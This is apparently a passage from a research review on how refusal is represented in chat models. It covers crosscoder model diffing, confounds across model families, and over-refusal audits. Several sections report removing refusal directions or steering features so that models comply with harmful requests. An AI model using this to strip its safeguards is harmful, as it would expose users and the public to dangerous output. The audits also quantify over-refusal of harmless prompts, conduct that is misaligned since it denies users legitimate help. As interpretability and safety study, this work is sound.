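These tests compare directions that researchers already knew to look for. Model diffing is a broader search for any changes between two models, including unexpected ones. One tool is the crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning a single dictionary of features for both.

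Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both versions read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat. For each feature j it computes one activation from the two together:

f_j = max(0, e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

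The vectors e and the number b are learned. The activation f_j is the same for both models, but each model has its own decoder vector d_j, which specifies what the feature adds to that model's activations:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + c_chat

Here c_base and c_chat are learned constants. If a feature's activation is 2 and its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for the base model and (1, 1) for the chat model, the feature adds (2, 0) to the base reconstruction and (2, 2) to the chat reconstruction.

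Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping most features inactive. The original loss is:

loss = ½ ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖ + ½ ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖ + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The last term charges for every active feature in proportion to the lengths of its decoder vectors, and μ sets the price. A feature that is useful to only one model should therefore end up with a decoder vector near zero for the other. Researchers measure this with:

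score = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two lengths]

The score is 0.5 when the base and chat vectors have equal lengths, which marks a shared feature. It is 1 when the base vector has length zero, which marks a chat-only feature, and 0 when the chat vector has length zero. Minder and colleagues counted features with scores above 0.9 as chat-only.

### Features wrongly marked as chat-only

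The original loss can also produce a base vector of length zero for a concept that the base model has. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens. In one, which they call complete shrinkage, the concept is present but weaker in the base model, and training the crosscoder shrinks its base vector to zero because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept then remains in the part of the base model's activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

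In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Suppose the concept has an activation of 2 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models. One shared feature adds μ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4μ to the loss. Two separate features add the same amount, μ × [2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0)] = 4μ. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, even though the split makes a concept the base model already had look new in the chat model.

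To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature's chat vector and found the multiple β that best fitted the base model's activations:

minimise Σ ‖β f_j d_j,chat − h_base‖²

They did the same for the chat model and divided the first β by the second. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, and its concept is present at full strength on all 100 in the chat model and on 90 in the base model. The ratio is about 0.9, so the feature is not chat-only. A ratio near 0 means that the base model really lacks the concept. They could also tell which of the two problems had occurred by applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error.

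Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder using BatchTopK instead of the penalty. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features in each batch, an average of 100 per token, so splitting a concept into two features uses two of those places instead of one. The new crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed.

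They also checked whether the features affected behavior. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They ranked 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder by score. At the start of an answer, adding the top half closed 50 percent of the gap, and adding the bottom half closed 6 percent. With the original crosscoder, ranking by the same score did not identify the features that most affected the predictions.

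### The refusal features that survived

Several of the chat-only features in the corrected crosscoder concern refusal, and they respond to different triggers. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes. It activated strongly after a user wrote "I really don't like french people!" but not after a question about building a bomb. This agrees with the evidence that refusal has several parts.

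About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at those tokens alone recovered at least as much of the chat model's behavior as adding the top half of the features. Post-training therefore changes a lot at the position where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse.

These features are not conclusive evidence that safety training creates refusal representations, because a crosscoder feature combines a direction with the inputs that activate it. Suppose the base model has a refusal direction that is active when one character in a story turns down another, and the chat model also activates it when a user asks about bombs. An ideal crosscoder would assign the new cases to a separate chat-only feature, even though the base model already had the direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their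 method cannot distinguish a new feature from an existing one that responds to different inputs.

The surviving features therefore show that the chat model represents some requests in ways the base model does not. Adding their vectors to the base model would test whether the directions themselves are new. If the vector from a chat-only refusal feature makes the base model refuse, safety training probably connected new requests to a direction the base model already had.

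### Comparing models of different designs

A crosscoder has separate decoder vectors for each model, so the two models don't need to share coordinates or even have activations of the same size. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used this flexibility to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

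The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up the tokens. If one model treats "1989" as one token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the method pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second's at "9", because both models have processed the whole number by that point. This worked for more than 99 percent of a sample of 1,000 texts. The crosscoder then learned roughly 131,000 features from 100 million pairs of activations in the models' middle layers.

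Ordinary crosscoders favor shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models lowers the loss more than a feature that helps reconstruct only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore made 5 percent of the features exclusive to each model by fixing those features' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. Because they chose the number of exclusive features before training the crosscoder, that number does not measure how different the models are.

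They checked the method in several ways:

- **Artificial data.** With 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually also marked more features as exclusive by mistake.
- **Transfer through shared features.** They translated a direction for flattery from Llama into Qwen, and it made Qwen flatter users in much the same way.
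- **A separate linear map.** They carried each exclusive feature into the other model with a map that did not involve the crosscoder, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the results were. Low similarity earned a high exclusivity score, up to 5.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder with three random seeds and also with smaller reserved shares.

Two of the clearest exclusive features concern politics. Qwen has a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which appeared in every training run. Qwen normally declines to discuss the events of June 4, 1989. Weakening the feature made it describe the protests and the killing of civilians, while strengthening the feature made it defend the government's actions. Llama has a feature for American exceptionalism, which appeared in four of five runs. Strengthening this feature made Llama praise the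 United States when asked to describe Italy.

GPT-OSS has a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright as a reason to refuse a request for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the original. The feature therefore controls refusal but not the ability to recall the work.

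### Design or training policy

The content of these features suggests that they come from training, since the number of layers or the form of attention would not give a network a position on Tiananmen Square. The copyright feature most likely reflects OpenAI's rules, and another feature found only in GPT-OSS makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model and the model it was compared with is dense. Despite this substantial difference in design, the clearest differences between the two still concern OpenAI's policy and the name GPT-OSS uses for itself.

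It is harder to tell which part of training is responsible. Qwen's feature may combine official language from Chinese web pages with refusals that Alibaba taught the model later. Llama's feature seems more likely to come from English-language text than from a policy, since Meta is unlikely to have trained the model to praise the United States when asked about Italy. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features come from. They also found a feature for Communist Party alignment in the DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek trained that model from the same base model as Qwen3-8B, so this is not independent confirmation. Comparing Qwen3-8B with that base model would help show whether the feature existed before post-training.

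The search was also more likely to find effects of policy than of architecture. The researchers had Claude read short descriptions of thousands of features and flag those related to topics such as censorship, bias or violence. A difference caused by architecture might have no recognizable topic, in which case this filter would discard it.

Most of the flagged features are no easier to explain. Claude flagged 251 exclusive features in Qwen and 351 in Llama, mainly about violence, sexual content and hacking. Many have a close counterpart among the other model's exclusive features. For instance, both models have an "exclusive" feature for attempts to bypass safety measures, and both refuse similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms. But the crosscoder may also have split shared concepts into pairs of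 exclusive features, the same error that Minder and colleagues found, especially since it had thousands of places reserved for exclusive features.

The exclusivity score does not resolve this, because features for hiking trails in Llama and leap years in Qwen also received the maximum score of 5, although both models surely represent hiking and calendars. A high score means that one linear map failed to transfer the feature's effect to the other model, and the map may just be poor for that feature. The political and copyright features are more convincing because steering them changed specific behavior and because the researchers found no counterparts to the political ones in the other model.

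### How the dictionary's training text affects the result

A dictionary's features also depend on the text used to train it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They used the same settings and amount of text for both, but trained one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. They then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from each set of features.

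A single feature from the chat dictionary came closer to the refusal direction than 32 features from the web dictionary combined. The top chat features were active on template tokens at the end of harmful requests, whereas the web dictionary's closest match responded to harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. Harmful requests are rare in web text, so a web dictionary of 32,768 features is unlikely to include one for them. Removing the chat dictionary's feature stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself, but a researcher using only the web dictionary might conclude that this model has no distinct refusal feature.

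The text used to train the autoencoder mattered more than whether the model had been through safety training. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat text rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. This is also modest evidence that post-training reuses the base model's features, since features learned from the base model alone could reproduce much of the chat model's refusal direction. But Kissane and colleagues studied one small model and trained only one autoencoder for each combination of model and text, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

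Both crosscoder studies mixed web text with chat text, which reduces this problem, but a kind of refusal that is rare in the chosen conversations could still go unnoticed. Crosscoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. In Gemma, that part accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behavior over full answers as the part the crosscoder captured.

Both studies also examined only a middle layer of each model. A crosscoder compares what two models represent at that layer but does not identify which attention heads or MLP blocks produced those representations.

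## Why differences between released models do not identify their cause

Most comparisons of refusal across models use released models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Each developer chooses its own architecture, tokenizer, pretraining text and refusal training, so a difference in how two released models refuse is the combined effect of all these choices, plus chance. The difference can't be attributed to architecture alone, and measuring the models more precisely doesn't show how much each choice contributed.

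### What the main families share

The table compares five models that often appear in refusal research. Most of the details come from the developers' reports: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Mistral 7B* (2023). For Qwen2.5, the numbers of layers and heads come from *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), and the training stages come from a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

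In grouped-query attention, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, the vectors that a head uses to look up earlier tokens. Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. SwiGLU and GeGLU are MLP designs in which one part of the block controls how much of another part's output passes through. They differ only in the function that sets this amount. Distillation trains a model to imitate a larger one.

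| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 | 36 | 42 | 32 |
| Attention | grouped-query | grouped-query, with added bias terms | grouped-query, with normalized queries and keys | grouped-query; every other layer reaches back only 4,096 tokens | grouped-query; layers in v0.1 reach back only 4,096 tokens |
| Attention heads / key-value heads | 32 / 8 | 28 / 4 | 32 / 8 | 16 / 8 | 32 / 8 |
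| Normalization | before each block | before each block | before each block | before and after each block | before each block |
| MLP | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | GeGLU | SwiGLU |
| Vocabulary | 128,000 | about 152,000 | about 152,000 | about 256,000 | 32,000 |
| Pretraining text | 15 trillion tokens | 18 trillion | 36 trillion, in 119 languages | 8 trillion, mainly English | not disclosed |
| Distillation | larger Llama used in post-training | none reported | from larger Qwen3 models, in post-training | from a larger model, in pretraining and post-training | none reported |
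| Post-training | six rounds of SFT and DPO | SFT, DPO, then GRPO | imitation of larger Qwen3 models | SFT, RLHF, then averaging of several models | SFT on public datasets |
| Chat template | header naming each speaker | markers around each turn | markers around each turn, with a switch for reasoning | markers around each turn; the assistant is called "model" | tags around each user request |

The five models differ much less in the upper rows than in the lower ones. All are dense transformers that read from left to right and use the same basic sequence of attention and MLP blocks. Jiang and colleagues list only a few changes from the original LLaMA. According to *MediaGPT* (2023), LLaMA already normalized the input to each block and used SwiGLU.

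The limited attention window in Gemma and Mistral has no direct effect on most refusal tests, because it matters only when the text is longer than 4,096 tokens. A request for help robbing a bank takes a few dozen tokens, including the template. The window could still have affected what the models learned from long documents. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) notes that Mistral v0.2 dropped the window, so for Mistral this difference depends on the version.

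Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are almost the same network. Both have 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, MLP blocks of 14,336 neurons, and the same number of heads. Llama has about 96,000 more vocabulary entries, and each needs 4,096 numbers in an input table and another 4,096 in an output table:

96,000 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 0.79 billion weights

That accounts for nearly all of the gap between Llama's 8.0 billion weights and Mistral's 7.2 billion.

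Llama and Mistral have very similar architectures, closer to each other than either is to Qwen's. But on Wu and colleagues' ambiguous prompts, Mistral behaved almost exactly like Qwen2.5, and both refused far more often than Llama. The gap between Llama and Mistral therefore almost certainly comes from training, the tokenizer or chance rather than architecture.

### What the training recipes do differently

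Some training differences directly involve refusal. Meta looked for overused phrases in its training data, such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and adjusted how often they appeared. Labunets found that refusals with more varied openings produce a less concentrated refusal signal, so this adjustment could have changed the geometry of refusal in Llama without any change to the architecture.

Google trained Gemma on examples in which it declines to answer rather than say something false, which could make its refusals based on knowledge more similar to those based on safety. Mistral's chat model had much lighter training than Gemma. Jiang and colleagues call it a "simple and preliminary demonstration" and rely on a system prompt for safety. With that prompt, the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in their test.

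The base models also differ in ways that the word "base" hides. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text, including instructions and answers to questions. Google pretrained Gemma 2 9B by distillation. Ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for the word that actually comes next, whereas distillation rewards it for matching all of the larger model's probabilities:

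distillation loss = −Σ P_teacher(k) log P_student(k)

Here k runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a character in a story asks for help with a crime, and the next word in the text is "Sure". Ordinary pretraining raises the probability that the model gives to "Sure". If the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.3, distillation trains the student to match both, including the 0.3 for a word that would begin a refusal. The refusals that researchers found in the Gemma base model could therefore come partly from its teacher.

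### One difference and two unknowns

Suppose a researcher removes one direction from each of two released models, and this stops 90 percent of refusals in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen. To learn why, the researcher would also need two models that nobody has released: Llama's network trained with Alibaba's recipe, and Qwen's network trained with Meta's. The last three columns give three possible sets of results. All numbers in this example are invented.

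| Model | Network | Recipe | Only design matters | Only the recipe matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (released) | Llama | Meta | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| b | Llama | Alibaba | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| c | Qwen | Meta | 30 | 90 | 80 |
| d (released) | Qwen | Alibaba | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The released models score 90 and 30 in every column, so they cannot show which column is true. With all four models, the researcher can calculate the average effect of each factor:

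design effect = ½ [(a − c) + (b − d)]

recipe effect = ½ [(a − b) + (c − d)]

In the last column, the design effect is ½ (10 + 30) = 20 points and the recipe effect is ½ (30 + 50) = 40 points. The four models also reveal whether the effect of the recipe depends on the network, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (a − b) − (c − d)

Meta's recipe adds 30 points in Llama's network but 50 in Qwen's, a difference of 30 − 50 = −20 points. Neither effect therefore fully describes what happens when a developer changes both the network and the recipe.

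When we add the two average effects, b and c cancel:

design effect + recipe effect = a − d

Comparing the two released models gives only this sum, 60 points. Testing more prompts would measure it more precisely but would not show how much comes from architecture and how much from training.

A factorial experiment, which trains every combination of the factors, would need more than four models in practice. Chang and colleagues showed that pretraining runs differ by chance even with the same data, so each of the four combinations needs at least two runs, for a total of eight models. Dividing the recipe into pretraining text, distillation and post-training would give four factors, including architecture, and 2⁴ = 16 combinations before any repeats. Adding more released families to the comparison is of limited help, because five models provide only four independent differences and the five models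 above differ in more than four ways.

Developers do test single design choices. Google trained versions of Gemma 2 9B with grouped-query attention and with ordinary attention, and they averaged 50.8 and 50.3 across four benchmarks. A deep version scored 52.0, and a wide one with the same number of weights scored 50.8. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) ran a distillation experiment on Llama 3's design and repeated it on Qwen3's, using models of about half a billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens, and the main findings held. So it is practical to change the network while holding the training fixed, at least for small models, but these experiments did not measure refusal.

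Nguyen and colleagues tested each of three methods in each of three base models, which separates the effect of the method from that of the base model. But each base model combines an architecture with its own pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two.

### Do families behave consistently?

If refusal stays the same across model sizes and generations within a family, something the models share may be the cause. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) make this argument in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, using an audit of 21 open chat models. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that it answers unsafely. The two were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses more harmless prompts is not generally safer.

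Al Hasan and Biswas report that both rates vary less within model families than between them. In their main example, over-refusal on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, rose only from 6.62 percent in Llama-2-7B to 8.61 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that post-training objectives shape safety behavior more than architecture does. The full results for the two families are less consistent. The second column comes from OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless prompts that sound risky.

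| Model | Over-refusal on ToxiGen | Over-refusal on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.62% | 10.38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 11.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61% | 3.67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99% | 0.26% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 3.24% | 0.85% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.67% | 2.91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32% | 0.80% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.58% | 0.17% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.43% | 0.32% |

Qwen's rate on ToxiGen is steady, but Llama's more than doubled between the second and third generations and then halved. The 70B Llama model refused fewer harmless prompts than any of the Qwen models. A statistical test of the difference between families gave p = 0.07 for over-refusal and p = 0.14 for harmful compliance, so chance could explain both. The test statistic for over-refusal matches a calculation from the three smaller Llama models and the three 7B Qwen models, so the test left out the 70B model, which fits the pattern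 worst.

Even perfect stability across generations would not identify post-training as the cause, because a model family also keeps much of its design, its sources of text and its developer's safety policy. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a stage of RLHF for safety, whereas Meta used SFT and DPO for Llama 3. If the small rise from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B shows stability despite this change in method, Meta's policy on what a model should refuse would explain it better than the mathematical objective. Al Hasan and Biswas use "objectives" loosely enough to include such policies.

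Other comparisons in the same audit support its conclusion better. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers, width and vocabulary, yet over-refusal fell from 17.08 to 8.61 percent on ToxiGen and from 11.12 to 3.67 percent on OR-Bench. Changes in training can therefore have a large effect on over-refusal without a new architecture.

The best comparison is between Qwen-2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. DeepSeek made the second model by training Qwen-2.5-32B to imitate answers from its larger R1 model, so the two share an architecture and a pretraining run, although the audit treats them as separate families. On the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-32B gave no unsafe answers, while DeepSeek-R1-32B gave unsafe answers to 15.69 percent.

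Post-training can also make a model more cautious. Rakuten built its 7B model by training Mistral 7B further, partly on Japanese text. Rakuten's model refused 7.58 percent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, compared with 0.04 percent for Mistral's own chat model. It gave unsafe answers to 2.34 percent of the toxic prompts, compared with 13.79 percent for Mistral's. Rakuten's extra pretraining may explain some of these differences, but the DeepSeek comparison does not have this confound.

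The exact rates of harmful compliance are uncertain because the two models that judged the answers often disagreed (r = 0.36). The judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 16 points, but it could explain smaller gaps.

These results are good evidence that post-training can change how often a model refuses. Like other behavioral results, they do not show whether the model's recognition of harm changed or only its decision to refuse. With closed models, a refusal may come from a separate safety system rather than the network. In May 2026, researchers gave 19 frontier models identical prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests that a separate system produced them.

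### Scale

Comparing two sizes from one model family seems to isolate scale, since the design and the developer stay the same. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, which tested seven small chat models, reports a large difference between two such models. The measure was each model's highest compliance with harmful requests after removing the refusal direction computed at any single layer.

| Model | Highest compliance after removing one direction |
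|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen-1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 80% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | about 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 15% |

One direction controlled most refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-3.2-1B the direction changed from layer to layer and no single direction had much effect. The paper concludes that the smaller model's refusals occupy a low-rank subspace, meaning they depend on a few directions together. The evidence only partly supports this, because removing four directions at once from the 1B model raised compliance only to 36 percent. Either something else maintains most of its refusals, or the method failed to find the right directions.

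The results also depended on the choice of layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction from layer 8 produced 10 percent compliance, the one from layer 9 produced 80 percent, and the one from layer 10 produced 34 percent. A search that skipped layer 9 would have made the 8B model look much less like Qwen.

Size alone cannot explain the pattern. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen-1.8B and Gemma 2B are all smaller than Llama-3.2-3B, yet one direction was enough in each. Within the Llama 3.2 pair, the larger model was slightly harder to control. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5 models supported more refusal directions rather than fewer.

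Meta made the small Llama models, 1B and 3B, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means cutting out parts of the network, and then training them to match the predictions of the 8B and 70B models, which is called distillation. Their refusals could be spread out because of their size, the pruning, the distillation or their post-training. Distillation alone is not enough to spread refusals out, since Alibaba distilled Qwen3-1.7B during post-training and one direction still controls its refusals almost completely. But Meta distilled its small models during pretraining, which might have a different effect. A 1B Llama trained from scratch on the same data would help separate these explanations.

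In other families, too, models of different sizes were trained differently. Google distilled Gemma 2 2B and 9B but trained the 27B from scratch, using 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens respectively. Meta found that Llama 3 8B needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B to reach comparable safety. A developer that wants the same behavior at every size may therefore have to train each size differently, which hides the effect of scale on behavior and confounds its effect on the models' internals with that of training.

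*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and recorded how often their refusals contained features such as an apology, a moral judgment or an alternative suggestion. The frequency of each feature differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and by 8.7 points between Qwen3 8B and 32B. The largest difference was in apologies, which appeared in 14 percent of the smaller Qwen model's refusals and 61 percent of the larger one's.

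The Llama difference is too small to mean much, because rates changed by about 3 points on average, even for the same prompts, when Li and colleagues collected new answers from 13 of the models. The Qwen difference is probably real, but scale may not be the cause. Alibaba trained the 8B model by distillation, while the 32B went through the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Distillation is not an obvious explanation either, since a student model should learn to refuse in its teacher's style. The wording of refusals is also weak evidence about mechanism, because a model can learn to apologize more without changing how it recognizes harm or decides to refuse.

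Evidence about refusal inside very large models is scarce. Researchers who removed refusal from 24 open models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, found that it was spread across many layers, especially in the largest models. The type of safety training and the architecture best predicted how well removal worked. But all the trillion-parameter models they tested use a mixture-of-experts design, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of routing. Arditi and colleagues studied dense models with up to 72 billion parameters, but each model family also had its own training recipe.

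A better test of scale would apply the same safety training procedure to several sizes of the same base model. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does part of this, using the same 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general prompts for models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. In one version of the training data, each model writes its own example answers, so the data changes with size. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the answers, so all three sizes can train on the same text. Measuring refusal directions in the models trained on Claude's answers would isolate the effect of scale better than comparing released chat models, although any differences in how the developer pretrained the three sizes would remain.

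### Natural experiments

Some released models share a base model or a training recipe. Economists call such cases natural experiments, because comparing the models resembles a controlled experiment even though nobody designed it as one.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B after post-training by Meta and by another group | design, tokenizer, pretraining and its random effects | which part of post-training matters |
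| Qwen2.5-32B after post-training by Alibaba and by DeepSeek | the same | the same, plus the effect of writing out reasoning |
| DeepSeek's recipe on Qwen and Llama models | the examples and method DeepSeek used | design, pretraining, earlier post-training and chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | nearly all of the design | tokenizer, the whole recipe and chance |

Comparing models that share a base model shows the effects of post-training most clearly. In the table's first comparison, from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, the two recipes produced overlapping but different refusal directions. The DeepSeek and Qwen pair has received less attention, even though the two models behave much more differently. If a harm probe trained on Alibaba's version and then frozen still worked on DeepSeek's, DeepSeek's training probably weakened the link between harm recognition and refusal. If the probe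 failed, the training may have changed the harm signal.

Even a clear result would apply to only one base model. In the invented example, the recipe's effect was 30 points in one network and 50 in the other, and the effect of real post-training could also depend on the base model.

DeepSeek trained both Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, so differences between the resulting models cannot come from the examples it used. But DeepSeek started its 7B model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 and its 70B model from Meta's finished chat model, and it released no Llama model at 32B. Comparing these models therefore mixes the effects of architecture with those of size and earlier training.

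Researchers can train models themselves to get a cleaner comparison, but many start from chat models. *DataRx* (2026), for example, added safety examples in several proportions while training the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics problems. In all three, greater safety generally came with more refusals of harmless prompts. This is evidence that the tradeoff does not depend on one model family, but each developer had already trained its model to refuse, as in Son and colleagues' experiment.

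Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have nearly identical designs, so researchers could use them to help separate the effects of architecture and training with less compute than training every combination from scratch. They could give both base models the same refusal training, several times each, and compare the resulting directions and components. Any consistent difference would come mainly from pretraining, the tokenizer or chance in the original runs. They could then train Gemma in the same way. If Gemma differed from Llama no more than Mistral did, there would be little reason to attribute the difference to its architecture. A much larger difference would make architecture a more plausible cause, although Gemma's distillation could still explain it.
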